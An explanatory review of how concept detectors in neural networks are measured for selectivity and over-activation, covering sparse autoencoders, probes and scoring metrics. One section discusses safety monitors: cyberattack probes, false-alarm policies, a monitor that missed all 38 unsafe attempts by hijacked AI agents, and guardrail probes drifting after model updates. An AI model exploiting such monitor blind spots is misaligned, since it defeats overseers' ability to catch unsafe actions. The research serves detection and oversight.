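# Selectivity of Concept Detectors in Neural Networks and the Training Losses That Control Over-Activation

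## What concept detectors are and what over-activation means

A concept detector is a unit or direction inside a neural network whose activation people read as a sign that some concept is present in the input. The concept may be something visual, such as "sky" or "dog snout", a topic in a text, or a property such as "this request asks for help with a cyberattack". The detector fires when its activation passes a threshold. Over-activation means firing on many inputs that do not contain the concept. Selectivity is the degree to which a detector responds to its concept and not to other things. Much of the research on selectivity concerns the training loss (the quantity that training minimises) and terms that can be added to it to make detectors fire less often or more exclusively.

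### The detector as a thresholded readout

A network turns each input into vectors of numbers, layer by layer. Take the vector x that one layer holds for one image patch or one token (a word or a piece of a word). Most concept detectors compute a single score from x and compare it with a threshold:

y = σ(w·x − b)

The vector w is a direction, the inner product w·x measures how far x extends along it, and b is the threshold. The sigmoid function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) maps w·x − b to a value y between 0 and 1, which exceeds one half exactly when w·x exceeds b.

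*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) uses this form for vision networks, with a simple model of how a network stores a concept. The vector is x = αs + βd, where s is the direction that carries the concept, α is the strength with which the concept is present, and βd is everything unrelated. The score is then w·x = α(w·s) + β(w·d). If w·s = 1 and w is perpendicular to d, the score is α. If w points slightly towards d, unrelated content also contributes to the score. With w·d = 0.2 and a threshold of 1, an input with α = 0 and β = 6 scores 1.2, so the detector fires even though the concept is absent.

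A single neuron fits the formula when w picks out one coordinate of the layer. Its activation function is usually a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and the neuron fires when its output is above zero. A supervised probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations from labelled examples. The linear probe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) averages the score w·x over all tokens of a prompt, adds a bias b, and flags the prompt if the sigmoid of the result exceeds a cut-off. Changing the cut-off has the same effect as changing b.

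Clustering produces detectors without needing concept labels. Doumanoglou and colleagues learn many pairs of w and b at once by softly assigning each image patch to a few clusters. A flat boundary separates each cluster from the rest, so each cluster is a linear classifier. A procedure called Network Dissection is then used to name each detector by comparing the regions where it fires with regions that people have annotated.

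In all these cases, w is a reading direction. It locates a concept in the input but does not show whether the network's later layers use that concept. To test this, Doumanoglou and colleagues vary the activation along s, the writing direction, and observe the output.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Many neurons are inconvenient as concept detectors because they are polysemantic: they respond to several unrelated concepts. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offered an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular, an arrangement called superposition. They trained a small network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent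 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. Features stored this way interfere with one another. Neighbouring corners lie 72 degrees apart, so a readout along one direction gives about 0.31 when only one neighbour is active at strength 1, and about 0.62 when both are. A threshold can filter out this noise as long as few features are active together. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity, and superposition may explain only some of the polysemantic neurons in real networks. But when features outnumber neurons, they cannot each have their own neuron, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) argues from the pigeonhole principle.

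The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo superposition. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder maps x to a long vector f, and its decoder rebuilds x from f:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each entry of f is a latent, and each latent has its own column of W_dec, the direction it adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Training minimises

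L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

in which the first term is the reconstruction loss, S is a penalty on activity and λ sets its weight. In the standard version S is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values in f. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, add to this general form an optional auxiliary term, whose purpose is to make sure that all latents fire. In other designs a hard rule replaces the penalty. A TopK SAE keeps only the K largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero.

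A ReLU latent is a detector in the sense of the formula above. Latent j is active exactly when w_j·x exceeds the fixed threshold w_j·b_dec − b_enc,j, where w_j is row j of the encoder. TopK latents fit the formula less closely because the score a latent must reach depends on how strongly the others respond to the same input.

Neither term of the loss measures whether a direction matches a concept. Training produces directions that reconstruct activations using only a few at a time, and a person or a language model names each direction afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate it. The name is a hypothesis about the detector, and it can be wrong without affecting the loss.

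### Firing often and firing wrongly

Over-activation can mean that a detector fires on too many inputs or that it fires when its concept is absent, and these faults need separate measures. The firing rate is the share of all inputs on which the detector fires. Precision is the share of its firings in which the concept is present. Recall is the share of inputs containing the concept on which it fires, and the false-positive rate is the share of inputs without the concept on which it fires.

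Suppose a concept occurs in 1% of inputs, and a detector for it has 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. Of 10,000 inputs, 100 contain the concept, and the detector fires on 90 of them. It also fires on 495 of the other 9,900. So 90 of its 585 firings are correct, a precision of about 15%. Its accuracy, the share of all inputs it classifies correctly, is nearly 95%, but a detector that never fired would have an accuracy of 99%.

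In general, if π is the share of inputs that contain the concept, r the recall and q the false-positive rate,

firing rate = πr + (1 − π)q

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)q)

Holding r at 90% and q at 5% and changing only how common the concept is gives the following.

| Inputs with the concept | Firing rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 15% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 67% |
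| 40% | 39% | 92% |

Here, the detector that fires most is also the most trustworthy. A high firing rate is not a fault if the concept is common. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found latents active on more than 10% of tokens that track a token's position in its sentence or paragraph, which is relevant to every prediction a language model makes. Conversely, a detector can fire on only one input in a thousand and still be wrong nine times out of ten when it fires.

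The firing rate becomes evidence of error once we know how common the concept is. Since recall cannot exceed 100%, precision cannot exceed the concept's prevalence, π, divided by the firing rate. If a detector fires on 6% of inputs but the concept is present in only 1%, at least five in six of its activations must be wrong.

A 5% false-positive rate is also lower than some real probes achieve. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) reports on probes that detect errors when a language model calls an external tool. With thresholds set for 90% recall, the probes on models of 70 billion parameters had an average false-positive rate of about 34% in the later layers, and those on models of about 8 billion had 50–60%. At a 34% false-positive rate, precision would be about 40% if one tool call in five were faulty, but under 3% if one in a hundred were. A probe that serves well on an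 unreliable model might therefore be nearly useless on a model that rarely makes errors.

Even a very accurate classifier can have noticeably lower precision. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial activations from 16,384 known features so that they could check each detector against the truth. Supervised probes for the 4,096 most frequent features had an average accuracy of 0.9998, or one wrong answer in 5,000, but their precision was 0.98, so one firing in fifty was false. The best SAEs reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for the probes. SAEs with more latents active per input had higher recall and lower precision.

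The threshold b controls a similar trade-off within a single detector. Raising it removes both false and true firings, in proportions that depend on how much the scores for inputs with and without the concept overlap. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, measured this overlap for concept directions in transformers, the usual architecture of language models. When they set the threshold so that only 2% of tokens without the concept exceeded it, about 40% of tokens with the concept exceeded it, on average, at the best layer. In one example, an image shows a dog reflected in a car mirror, and both the "animal" and "person" directions activate on the dog. The very highest scores were much more reliable than the rest, and most images containing a concept had at least one token with such a score.

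Weak activations of SAE latents also have a reputation for being unreliable. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows a latent whose lower activations include "shuttle" in a text unrelated to space and "enterprise" in a reference to the aircraft carrier rather than the Space Shuttle Enterprise. A name based on a latent's strongest examples may therefore not hold when every value above zero counts as a firing. Zero is still a common threshold, and Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) use it deliberately in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* when comparing latents with human labels, so that a latent that encodes different concepts at different strengths scores badly. Such comparisons, and the selectivity indices built on them, need labelled data.

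### Sparsity per input and sparsity per detector

Many training losses act on how much detectors fire, regardless of whether they fire correctly. They do this in two directions, which can be seen in a table of inputs against detectors where each dot marks a firing.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | Detectors active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | ● | ● | | | | | 2 |
| Input 2 | ● | | ● | | | | 2 |
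| Input 3 | ● | | | ● | | | 2 |
| Input 4 | ● | | | | ● | | 2 |
| Input 5 | ● | | | | | ● | 2 |
| Input 6 | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | 6 |
| Inputs fired on | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 16 |

Per-input sparsity means that few detectors are active on any one input (a row), and per-detector sparsity means that any one detector is active on few inputs (a column). Either can hold without the other. Removing input 6 would make every row sparse, but detector A would still fire on every remaining input. If we removed only detector A instead, every column would be sparse, but input 6 would still activate all the remaining detectors.

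The older literature calls these population sparsity and lifetime sparsity, terms it shares with neuroscience. Ngiam, Koh and colleagues noted in *Sparse Filtering* that a representation can have one without the other, and added a third property, high dispersal, which requires all detectors to be about equally active. Dispersal links rows to columns, because if every input activates few detectors and the activity is spread evenly, no detector can fire on every input. *No more meta-parameter tuning in unsupervised sparse feature learning* (2014) uses a stricter version, which requires exactly one active output per input and requires every output to be active on the same number of inputs.

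L0, the average number of latents active per input, equals the sum of all the latents' firing rates, because the total number of firings is the same whether counted by input or by latent. An SAE with 4,096 latents and an L0 of 25 therefore has an average firing rate of 0.6%, but individual latents can be far from that average. A latent that fires on every input adds 1 to L0, as do 25 latents that each fire on a different 4% of inputs, so a loss that only counts active latents does not distinguish between the two cases.

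Over-activation happens in practice. *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders* (2014) describes image filters trained with a rule that leaves each filter only one active position per image. Without a separate limit on how many images each filter could respond to, the filters contributed to every training image. Sun and colleagues likewise report that a substantial fraction of SAE latents are active on 10% to 50% of tokens, despite the sparsity constraint.

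Column sparsity limits only how often a detector fires, so a detector restricted to 1% of inputs can still fire on inputs that don't contain its concept.

### Where people rely on a firing

Explanations of model behaviour often infer that a concept is present because a latent named after it is active, for example that a model is reasoning because its "reasoning" latent is active. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested that inference. The study selected latents that were much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text, and so would ordinarily be considered selective. It then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each latent into text that contained no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of the selected latents became active. For the others,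 a language model wrote non-reasoning passages that activated them and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not. No latent passed all the tests. Many of these latents detected words that accompany reasoning, which the original comparison could not distinguish from reasoning itself because the two occurred together in the data.

Circuit analysis makes the problem worse because it relies on several labels at once. *Circuit Tracing* draws a graph of the steps a language model takes on one prompt, with interpretable components as nodes. People or programs then group the nodes by their descriptions. In *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs*, a language model does the grouping from the descriptions alone, and on a two-step task about capitals it recovered the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. The grouped graph is only as accurate as its labels are on that particular prompt. If a chain has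 five nodes whose labels each have 80% precision, and the errors are independent, all five labels are right about a third of the time.

When a detector used for monitoring fires, it triggers an action. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes now deployed in Gemini. Harmful cybersecurity requests closely resemble legitimate security work. When choosing a threshold, the team gives the most weight to false alarms on benign material, which they call overtriggering.

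Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that a 5% false-alarm rate per check becomes a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent checks of the same harmless task. Gao also shows that the usual summary score, AUROC, is a poor guide to false alarms. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. One monitor for hijacked AI agents had an AUROC of 0.92, but with its threshold set for 5% false alarms per task, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Gao considers the test too small to be conclusive, having planned for at least 40 such cases, but zero out of 38 is hard to attribute to chance.

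Over-activation can also appear in a detector that has not itself changed. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies probes that flag harmful prompts and stay fixed while developers update the underlying language model. Ordinary updates shifted the false-positive rate at the old threshold but left AUROC almost unchanged. Resetting the threshold on harmless prompts brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. In those cases, the direction w still worked and only b needed updating. Changing b cannot fix a detector like those of Ma and colleagues, because w itself tracks the wrong thing.

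## Measuring selectivity with labelled concepts

Researchers can compare a detector's activations with labels that mark which inputs contain a concept. Some scores compare average activations, others count correct and incorrect firings, and others measure how much information an activation gives about the label. The choice of score matters because a detector can be close to the maximum on one and close to zero on another.

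### Scores based on average activation

The class selectivity index is modelled on indices that neuroscientists use to describe how strongly a nerve cell prefers one stimulus. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) adapted it to image classifiers in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. They average a unit's activation over the test images of each class and take the highest of these class averages, μ_max. They then compare it with μ_rest, the mean activation across all the other classes:

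index = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

In *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) average a convolutional unit's activation over all positions in an image before computing the selectivity index, because the unit computes the same feature at every position. If activations are never negative, the index runs from 0, when the unit's average activation is the same for every class, to 1, when the unit is active for only one class. They add a tiny constant to the denominator so that a dead unit doesn't give zero divided by zero. They also build the index into a training loss.

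A simpler score for neurons in language models is the difference of mean activations. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, use it to rank neurons for grammatical attributes such as number or tense. If q(z) is the average activation vector of all words whose attribute has the value z, the scores are

r = Σ |q(z) − q(z′)|

with the sum running over pairs of values. Each entry of r belongs to one neuron. For an attribute with two values, such as singular and plural, it is the absolute difference between two means. In a multilingual version of the language model BERT, the 100 top-ranked neurons for number in Spanish included 70 of the top 100 for French, where chance would predict 13. The ranking therefore picks up something systematic.

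Unlike the index, this difference depends on the scale of the activations. A neuron that averages 10 on plurals and 9 on singulars scores 1, while one that averages 0.5 and 0 scores only 0.5, even though their indices are 0.05 and 1. The means also leave out words that lack the attribute, so a "plural" neuron can fire on every preposition without affecting its score.

Averages also don't show how activity is spread over inputs. A mean of 0.1 may come from weak activity on every input or from full activity on one input in ten.

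### Precision, average precision and overlap

Precision depends on the chosen threshold. Average precision (AP) removes that choice. It lowers the threshold step by step from the highest activation, and at each step n records the precision P_n and the recall R_n:

AP = Σ (R_n − R_(n−1)) P_n

The sum is the area under the precision-recall curve, and it equals 1 when every input with the concept ranks above every input without it.

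Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, used AP to look for "expert units" in language models. They represented each of 1,641 concepts, mostly senses of English words, by 100 to 1,000 sentences that contain it and 100 to 1,000 that do not. A unit's score for a sentence was its highest activation on any token. In the larger version of RoBERTa, which has 221,184 units, the median word sense had seven units with an AP of at least 0.95.

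The result depends heavily on the negative sentences, which are those without the concept. For 1,344 of the concepts, the negative sentences lacked the keyword, so a unit that responds to "note" in any meaning could pass as a detector for musical notes. In RoBERTa, almost all of these concepts had a unit with an AP above 0.90. For the other 297, the negative sentences contained the same word in a different meaning, and the best AP varied widely. In each of the ten models tested, at most 6% of these 297 concepts had a unit with an AP of 0.985 or more.

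In vision networks, labels can mark the exact pixels that a concept occupies. Network Dissection, the procedure that Doumanoglou and colleagues used to name their clusters, works with such labels. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Network Dissection* together with a dataset of images annotated for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. For each unit they

1. record the activation at every position of every image;
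2. set a threshold that only the top 0.5% of these activations exceed;
3. enlarge each activation map to the size of the image and mark the region M above the threshold;
4. compare M with the region L that people labelled with the concept.

The score is the intersection over union (IoU), with both areas summed over the dataset:

IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

If the IoU exceeds 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for the concept. If a unit exceeds this threshold for several concepts, its label is the concept with the highest IoU.

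That cut-off is low, because a unit reaches an IoU of 0.04 when its precision and recall, measured in pixels, are both about 8% (1/IoU = 1/precision + 1/recall − 1). Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. This justifies using 0.04 to compare networks, but it is little evidence of whether to trust a single unit. To check the names, they showed raters the image patches that most activated each unit in the network AlexNet. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of names written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. Both comparisons covered only units that people had already found interpretable.

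The threshold in step 2 also gives every unit the same firing rate, 0.5% of positions. A unit that is weakly active across half of all images looks the same as a unit that is silent outside its top 0.5%, so Network Dissection cannot reveal over-activation at a threshold of zero.

Bau and colleagues showed that selectivity belongs to particular directions. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which mixes the units but preserves all the information they carry. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. We therefore cannot infer how selective a classifier's units are from its accuracy.

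The same overlap score works for language models if whole sentences replace pixels. According to the survey by Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, Mu and Andreas marked the sentences on which a neuron's activation exceeds a threshold and the sentences that contain a concept, then computed the IoU of the two sets.

### One detector, several scores

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 equally common classes. Unit A fires at strength 1 on 90% of the images in one class and on 10% of all other images. The class averages are 0.9 and 0.1, so its selectivity index is (0.9 − 0.1)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. But out of 100,000 images, only 100 belong to that class. The unit fires on 90 of them and on 9,990 others, so its precision is 90/10,080, or about 0.9%.

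Two more units show other ways the scores can differ. Unit B fires on 5% of the images in the class and never on anything else. Unit C fires on every image, with strength 9 on images in the class and strength 1 on all others. Precision, recall and IoU in the table count any activation above zero as firing, and IoU compares sets of images.

| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity index | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
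| Difference of means | 0.8 | 0.05 | 8 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 100% | 0.1% |
| Recall | 90% | 5% | 100% |
| IoU | 0.9% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Average precision | 0.8% | 5% | 100% |

A and C have the same index, although a threshold of 5 would make C a perfect detector and no threshold would do that for A. The index gives equal weight to the class and to all other images, even though the other images outnumber the class 999 to 1. B has a perfect index and perfect precision but misses 95% of its class.

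Average precision (AP) separates A from C, but like precision it depends on how common the concept is. In a test set where half of the images belonged to the class, unit A would have an AP of 0.86. Suau and colleagues used sets that were much more balanced than ordinary text, where any one word sense is rare, so an AP of 0.95 on their data does not imply similar precision on ordinary text.

The scores can also favour different names for the same detector. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives the example of a neuron that fires on dogs and cats and nothing else. Precision, as defined here, is perfect for both "pet" and "animal", since every firing is on an animal. Recall is perfect for "pet", "dog" and "cat", since the neuron fires on every dog and every cat. (The paper swaps the two terms because it treats the name as a prediction of the neuron's activity.) IoU is perfect only for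 "pet", so it is the safer score for choosing a name, but a single IoU value doesn't show whether a detector fires too often or too rarely.

### The dispute over object detectors

These disagreements have affected what researchers believe about real networks. Zhou and colleagues reported many "object detectors" in the hidden layers of image classifiers. They took the 60 images that activated a unit most strongly and asked people what the critical patches showed. If more than 75% showed the same thing, for example 50 lamps out of 60, they counted the unit as a detector. Morcos and colleagues also found many units with a high selectivity index, but these units were not especially important to the network's performance.

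Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied these measures and several others to the same units. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They then analysed 5,210 units from its last three hidden layers. For the top-60 measure they replaced the human raters with ImageNet's class labels. They also computed the recall that each unit achieves at 100% and at 95% precision, and its informedness:

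informedness = recall + specificity − 1

Specificity is one minus the false-positive rate. For each unit, the study searched for the class and threshold with the highest informedness.

Both the top-60 precision and the selectivity index gave misleadingly high estimates of selectivity. The units that looked most selective missed most of their class, fired on many other images, or both. No unit in the study came close to being a "grandmother cell", a unit whose activation is higher for every member of one category than for anything else. Earlier work by the same group had found such units in small recurrent networks trained to remember sequences of words. The study also examined units that Network Dissection had labelled as object detectors in two later networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. These, too, had poor recall and high false-alarm rates.

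The top-60 measure can mislead because it covers so few images. AlexNet correctly classified about 720 images per class on average, so even if all 60 top images belong to one class, they are only about 8% of that class's correctly classified images. The measure leaves out the other 92%, along with hundreds of thousands of other images further down the ranking.

The false-alarm figures, some of which exceed 99%, are not false-positive rates. They give the share of activating images that lie outside the class, which is one minus precision. Unit A would have a false-alarm figure of 99.1%, with a false-positive rate of 10%. When a class is this rare, even a fairly selective unit gets a high false-alarm figure. Informedness can instead make a unit look too selective because, like the index, it ignores how rare the class is. Unit A scores 0.8 on both. Recall at 95% precision avoids both problems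 and is the strongest evidence in the study's design, since it measures how much of a class a unit can detect when 95% of the images that activate it belong to that class.

Part of the low precision could come from the labels, because ImageNet gives each photograph only one class. A unit that responds to wheels will seem to raise false alarms whichever class it is matched with, since buses, bicycles and tractors all have wheels. The low precision still counts against reading a unit as a detector for "bus", which is the claim that Gale and colleagues tested.

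Leavitt and Morcos, who cite 2019 work by Gale's group, kept the index in their experiments because it is easy to compute, resembles other common measures and is differentiable. They also checked their training method with a second selectivity metric. This approach is reasonable for studying what happens when average selectivity rises or falls, but it does not answer the objection about rare classes.

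Philosophers have also taken up the dispute. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) proposes two conditions for part of a network to represent a concept. The part must be active when the concept is present, and removing or changing it must affect how the network uses the concept. Freiesleben judges the evidence that single units meet these conditions to be very weak. Räz, whose work Freiesleben discusses, finds the evidence from Network Dissection and similar methods compelling, but calls for a wider range of methods.

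None of the scores above measures the second condition, and experiments that test it suggest that a selective unit can fail to meet it. When Morcos and colleagues switched off units one at a time in networks trained on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10, the more selective units tended to matter less (a correlation of −0.43). *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) points out that later experiments, which switched off many units together, suggested a mild benefit from selectivity. If several units carry the same information, removing one may have little effect.

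### Scores based on mutual information

Morcos and colleagues also measured mutual information, the amount by which knowing a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, lowered the selectivity index of units but raised their mutual information. Both can happen together because a unit can carry information about many classes at once.

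Mutual information also gives unit A an intermediate score. Knowing whether A fires removes about 22% of the uncertainty about whether an image belongs to the class. That is far more than its 0.9% precision might suggest, because an image on which A does not fire is about nine times less likely than average to belong to the class.

Two studies from 2026 turn this quantity into separate scores for saliency and selectivity. Saliency measures how strongly a neuron is linked to a concept, and selectivity measures how specialised the neuron is for that concept. Both studies examine TabPFN, a model trained to make predictions from tables of data, on emergency department records. The concepts are diagnostic codes, and the tasks include predicting whether a patient will die in hospital or need intensive care.

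Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, first rank all neurons by their mutual information with a concept. For neuron i and concept j, let p(i, j) be the share of neurons that do at least as well as neuron i. The scores are

surprisal(i, j) = −log p(i, j)

selectivity(i, j) = surprisal(i, j) / Σ_c surprisal(i, c)

They measure saliency by surprisal, which is highest for the top-ranked neuron even if that neuron's mutual information is small in absolute terms. Selectivity is a concept's share of a neuron's total surprisal over all C concepts.

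The significance test compares these scores with those expected if no neuron preferred any concept. Under that assumption, and treating the scores as independent, the chance that a given concept's share is at least s is (1 − s)^(C−1). With 20 concepts, a share of 0.3 or more would occur by chance in about one in 900 neuron-concept pairs, or about 50 pairs across the study's 2,304 neurons. To correct for this, Knauer and Rodner multiply the smaller of the two p-values, for surprisal and for selectivity, by twice the number of pairs.

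After the correction, surprisal alone can never be significant. Its p-value is p(i, j) itself, which cannot be smaller than 1/N for N neurons, and multiplying 1/N by 2NC gives 2C, which is always above 1. Knauer and Rodner acknowledge that selectivity effectively decides the outcome.

For each of four tasks, they tested the pair with the best combination of the two scores, and two of the four pairs were significant. In the intensive-care task, one neuron had a selectivity of 0.73 for congenital malformations. In the hospitalisation task, another had a selectivity of 0.62 for transport accidents. The pair for a combined outcome of death or intensive care had the highest possible surprisal but was far from significant because its selectivity was only 0.30. No neuron had a selectivity above 0.73 on any task, and they conclude that they found no grandmother cells.

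Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) revised both measures for *ConceptTracer*, an interactive tool for exploring neurons. Saliency is now the mutual information itself, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and selectivity is the concept's share of the neuron's total saliency. They also replaced the formula for chance with a permutation test. The test repeatedly shuffles diagnoses among patients, keeping each patient's set intact so that related conditions still occur together, and counts how often the shuffled data produce scores as high as the real ones. This avoids assuming that scores are independent, which is implausible when diagnoses overlap.

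With a newer version of TabPFN, under 1% of neurons were significantly salient and selective for a concept. The best neuron-concept pairs involved conditions such as cancer, depression, obesity and heart failure. They did not include congenital malformations or transport accidents, the significant concepts in the earlier study. The second study used a different model, different scores and a different test, and it removed rare diagnoses, so it is unclear which change explains the difference. Until someone separates these factors, the individual neurons in the first study are weak evidence that the model has dedicated detectors for those two concepts.

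Selectivity in both studies depends on the list of concepts. A neuron equally linked to all 24 broad diagnostic categories in *ConceptTracer* would have a selectivity of about 4% for each, while one equally linked to the 354 most specific diagnoses would have 0.3%. The significant pairs accordingly fell into two clusters, with higher values for the broad categories. Responding to something absent from the list would not lower a neuron's score. Mutual information also ignores direction, so a neuron that stops firing when a condition is present can score as high as one that fires. A selectivity of 0.73 therefore does not mean that 73% of a neuron's firings are correct.

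### What selectivity means for probes

In research on probes, "selectivity" usually has a different meaning, introduced by Hewitt and Liang (2019) in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They were concerned that a probe might learn a task itself instead of reading the answer from the network's activations. For example, a part-of-speech probe could identify the word each activation vector represents and memorise that "walk" is a verb.

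To estimate how much a probe can memorise, they train a second probe of the same kind on a control task. Each word in the vocabulary receives a random part of speech, and every occurrence of the word keeps that label regardless of context. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so the probe has to memorise them. Then

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang tested this on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model.

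| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise random labels almost as well as it learns real ones. Shrinking the hidden layer reduced memorisation with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a probe during training, did not reliably help. Measuring selectivity can also change how layers compare. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). This may be because the word is easier to identify from the first layer.

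Antverg and Belinkov used the same measure to explain why one kind of probe was often more accurate with randomly chosen neurons than another was with the neurons ranked best for it. The more accurate probe had lower selectivity, which suggested that it was memorising words. Its accuracy was therefore poor evidence about which neurons encode the attribute.

Critics have questioned whether a control task isolates the probe's capacity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that assigning each word a fixed random label can produce a fairly trivial task that doesn't resemble natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task fell substantially when the probes read from a randomly initialised model instead of a trained one. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, which makes selectivity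 scores from different models hard to compare. *Information-Theoretic Probing* also proposed a rival criterion, but it may not differ much from selectivity in practice, since *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that the two have very similar errors when both use the same loss. Hewitt and Liang's definition is still used, for instance in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

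A probe can be selective in this sense and still over-activate. Many of the latents that Ma and colleagues tested responded to words that accompany reasoning. A simple probe that did the same could recognise reasoning accurately in its test data and do badly on random labels, so its selectivity would be high despite its false alarms on other text.

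## Measuring selectivity when no labels exist

No labelled dataset covers every concept that an SAE's latents might respond to, and one dictionary can hold more than 100,000 latents. Researchers therefore have one language model describe each latent and a second model, the judge, test the description. The resulting auto-interpretability score measures how well the description predicts where the latent fires. Whether the score reveals over-activation depends on which texts the judge sees and how researchers average the results.

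### From activations to a score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the method at OpenAI for the neurons of GPT-2. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe the procedure:

1. Run many texts through the network and record the neuron's activation on every token.
2. Show GPT-4 the five 64-token excerpts with the highest activations, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and ask for a description.
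3. Give GPT-4 the description and new excerpts without activations, and ask it to predict a number from 0 to 10 for each token.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

A score of 1 means the description predicts the activations perfectly, and a score near 0 means it doesn't help predict them. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL scored at least 0.8.

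This test, known as simulation, is expensive because it needs a prediction for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) presents two cheaper tests. In detection, the judge reads whole passages and decides whether the latent fires on each. In fuzzing, the judge reads passages with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens activate the latent. Scoring 1.5 million latents this way cost about $1,300, compared with roughly $200,000 for earlier methods. The new scores had a correlation of 0.61 with simulation scores, so the tests often give different results about which latents have good descriptions.

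None of these tests checks whether a latent responds to a single concept. Zhang and Wang point out that a latent with five unrelated triggers can score as high as a latent with one, if the description lists all five.

### Why weak activations fit the description worse

Suppose a latent computes a score for each text. The score averages 4 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1 in both cases. The concept occurs in 1% of texts. The latent fires when the score exceeds 2, and its activation is the excess over 2. In 100,000 texts, we would expect these firings:

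| Activation | Firings | Concept present | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 2,255 | 136 | 6% |
| 1 to 2 | 472 | 341 | 72% |
| Above 2 | 503 | 500 | 99% |
| All | 3,230 | 977 | 30% |

Texts without the concept outnumber texts with it by 99 to 1, so they produce most of the weak activations even though only about 2% of them score above the threshold. Almost none of them reach a high activation. Interference between features in superposition is one source of these false activations.

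Real latents seem to behave similarly. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) lists small activations that "don't seem interpretable" among the flaws of current SAEs, but gives no figures. Goldberg and colleagues also found that the highest scores of concept directions were much more reliable than the rest.

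Part of the mismatch can come from the description instead of the latent. If a latent responds to vehicles but its strongest examples are all fire engines, a model given only those examples will write "fire engines", and weaker activations on vans will look like errors. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions scored significantly better when the model was given examples from the whole range of activations than when it was given only the strongest. A weak activation that doesn't match the description is therefore evidence against the description, but it shows over-activation only if no better description would cover it.

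### Which test texts reveal over-activation

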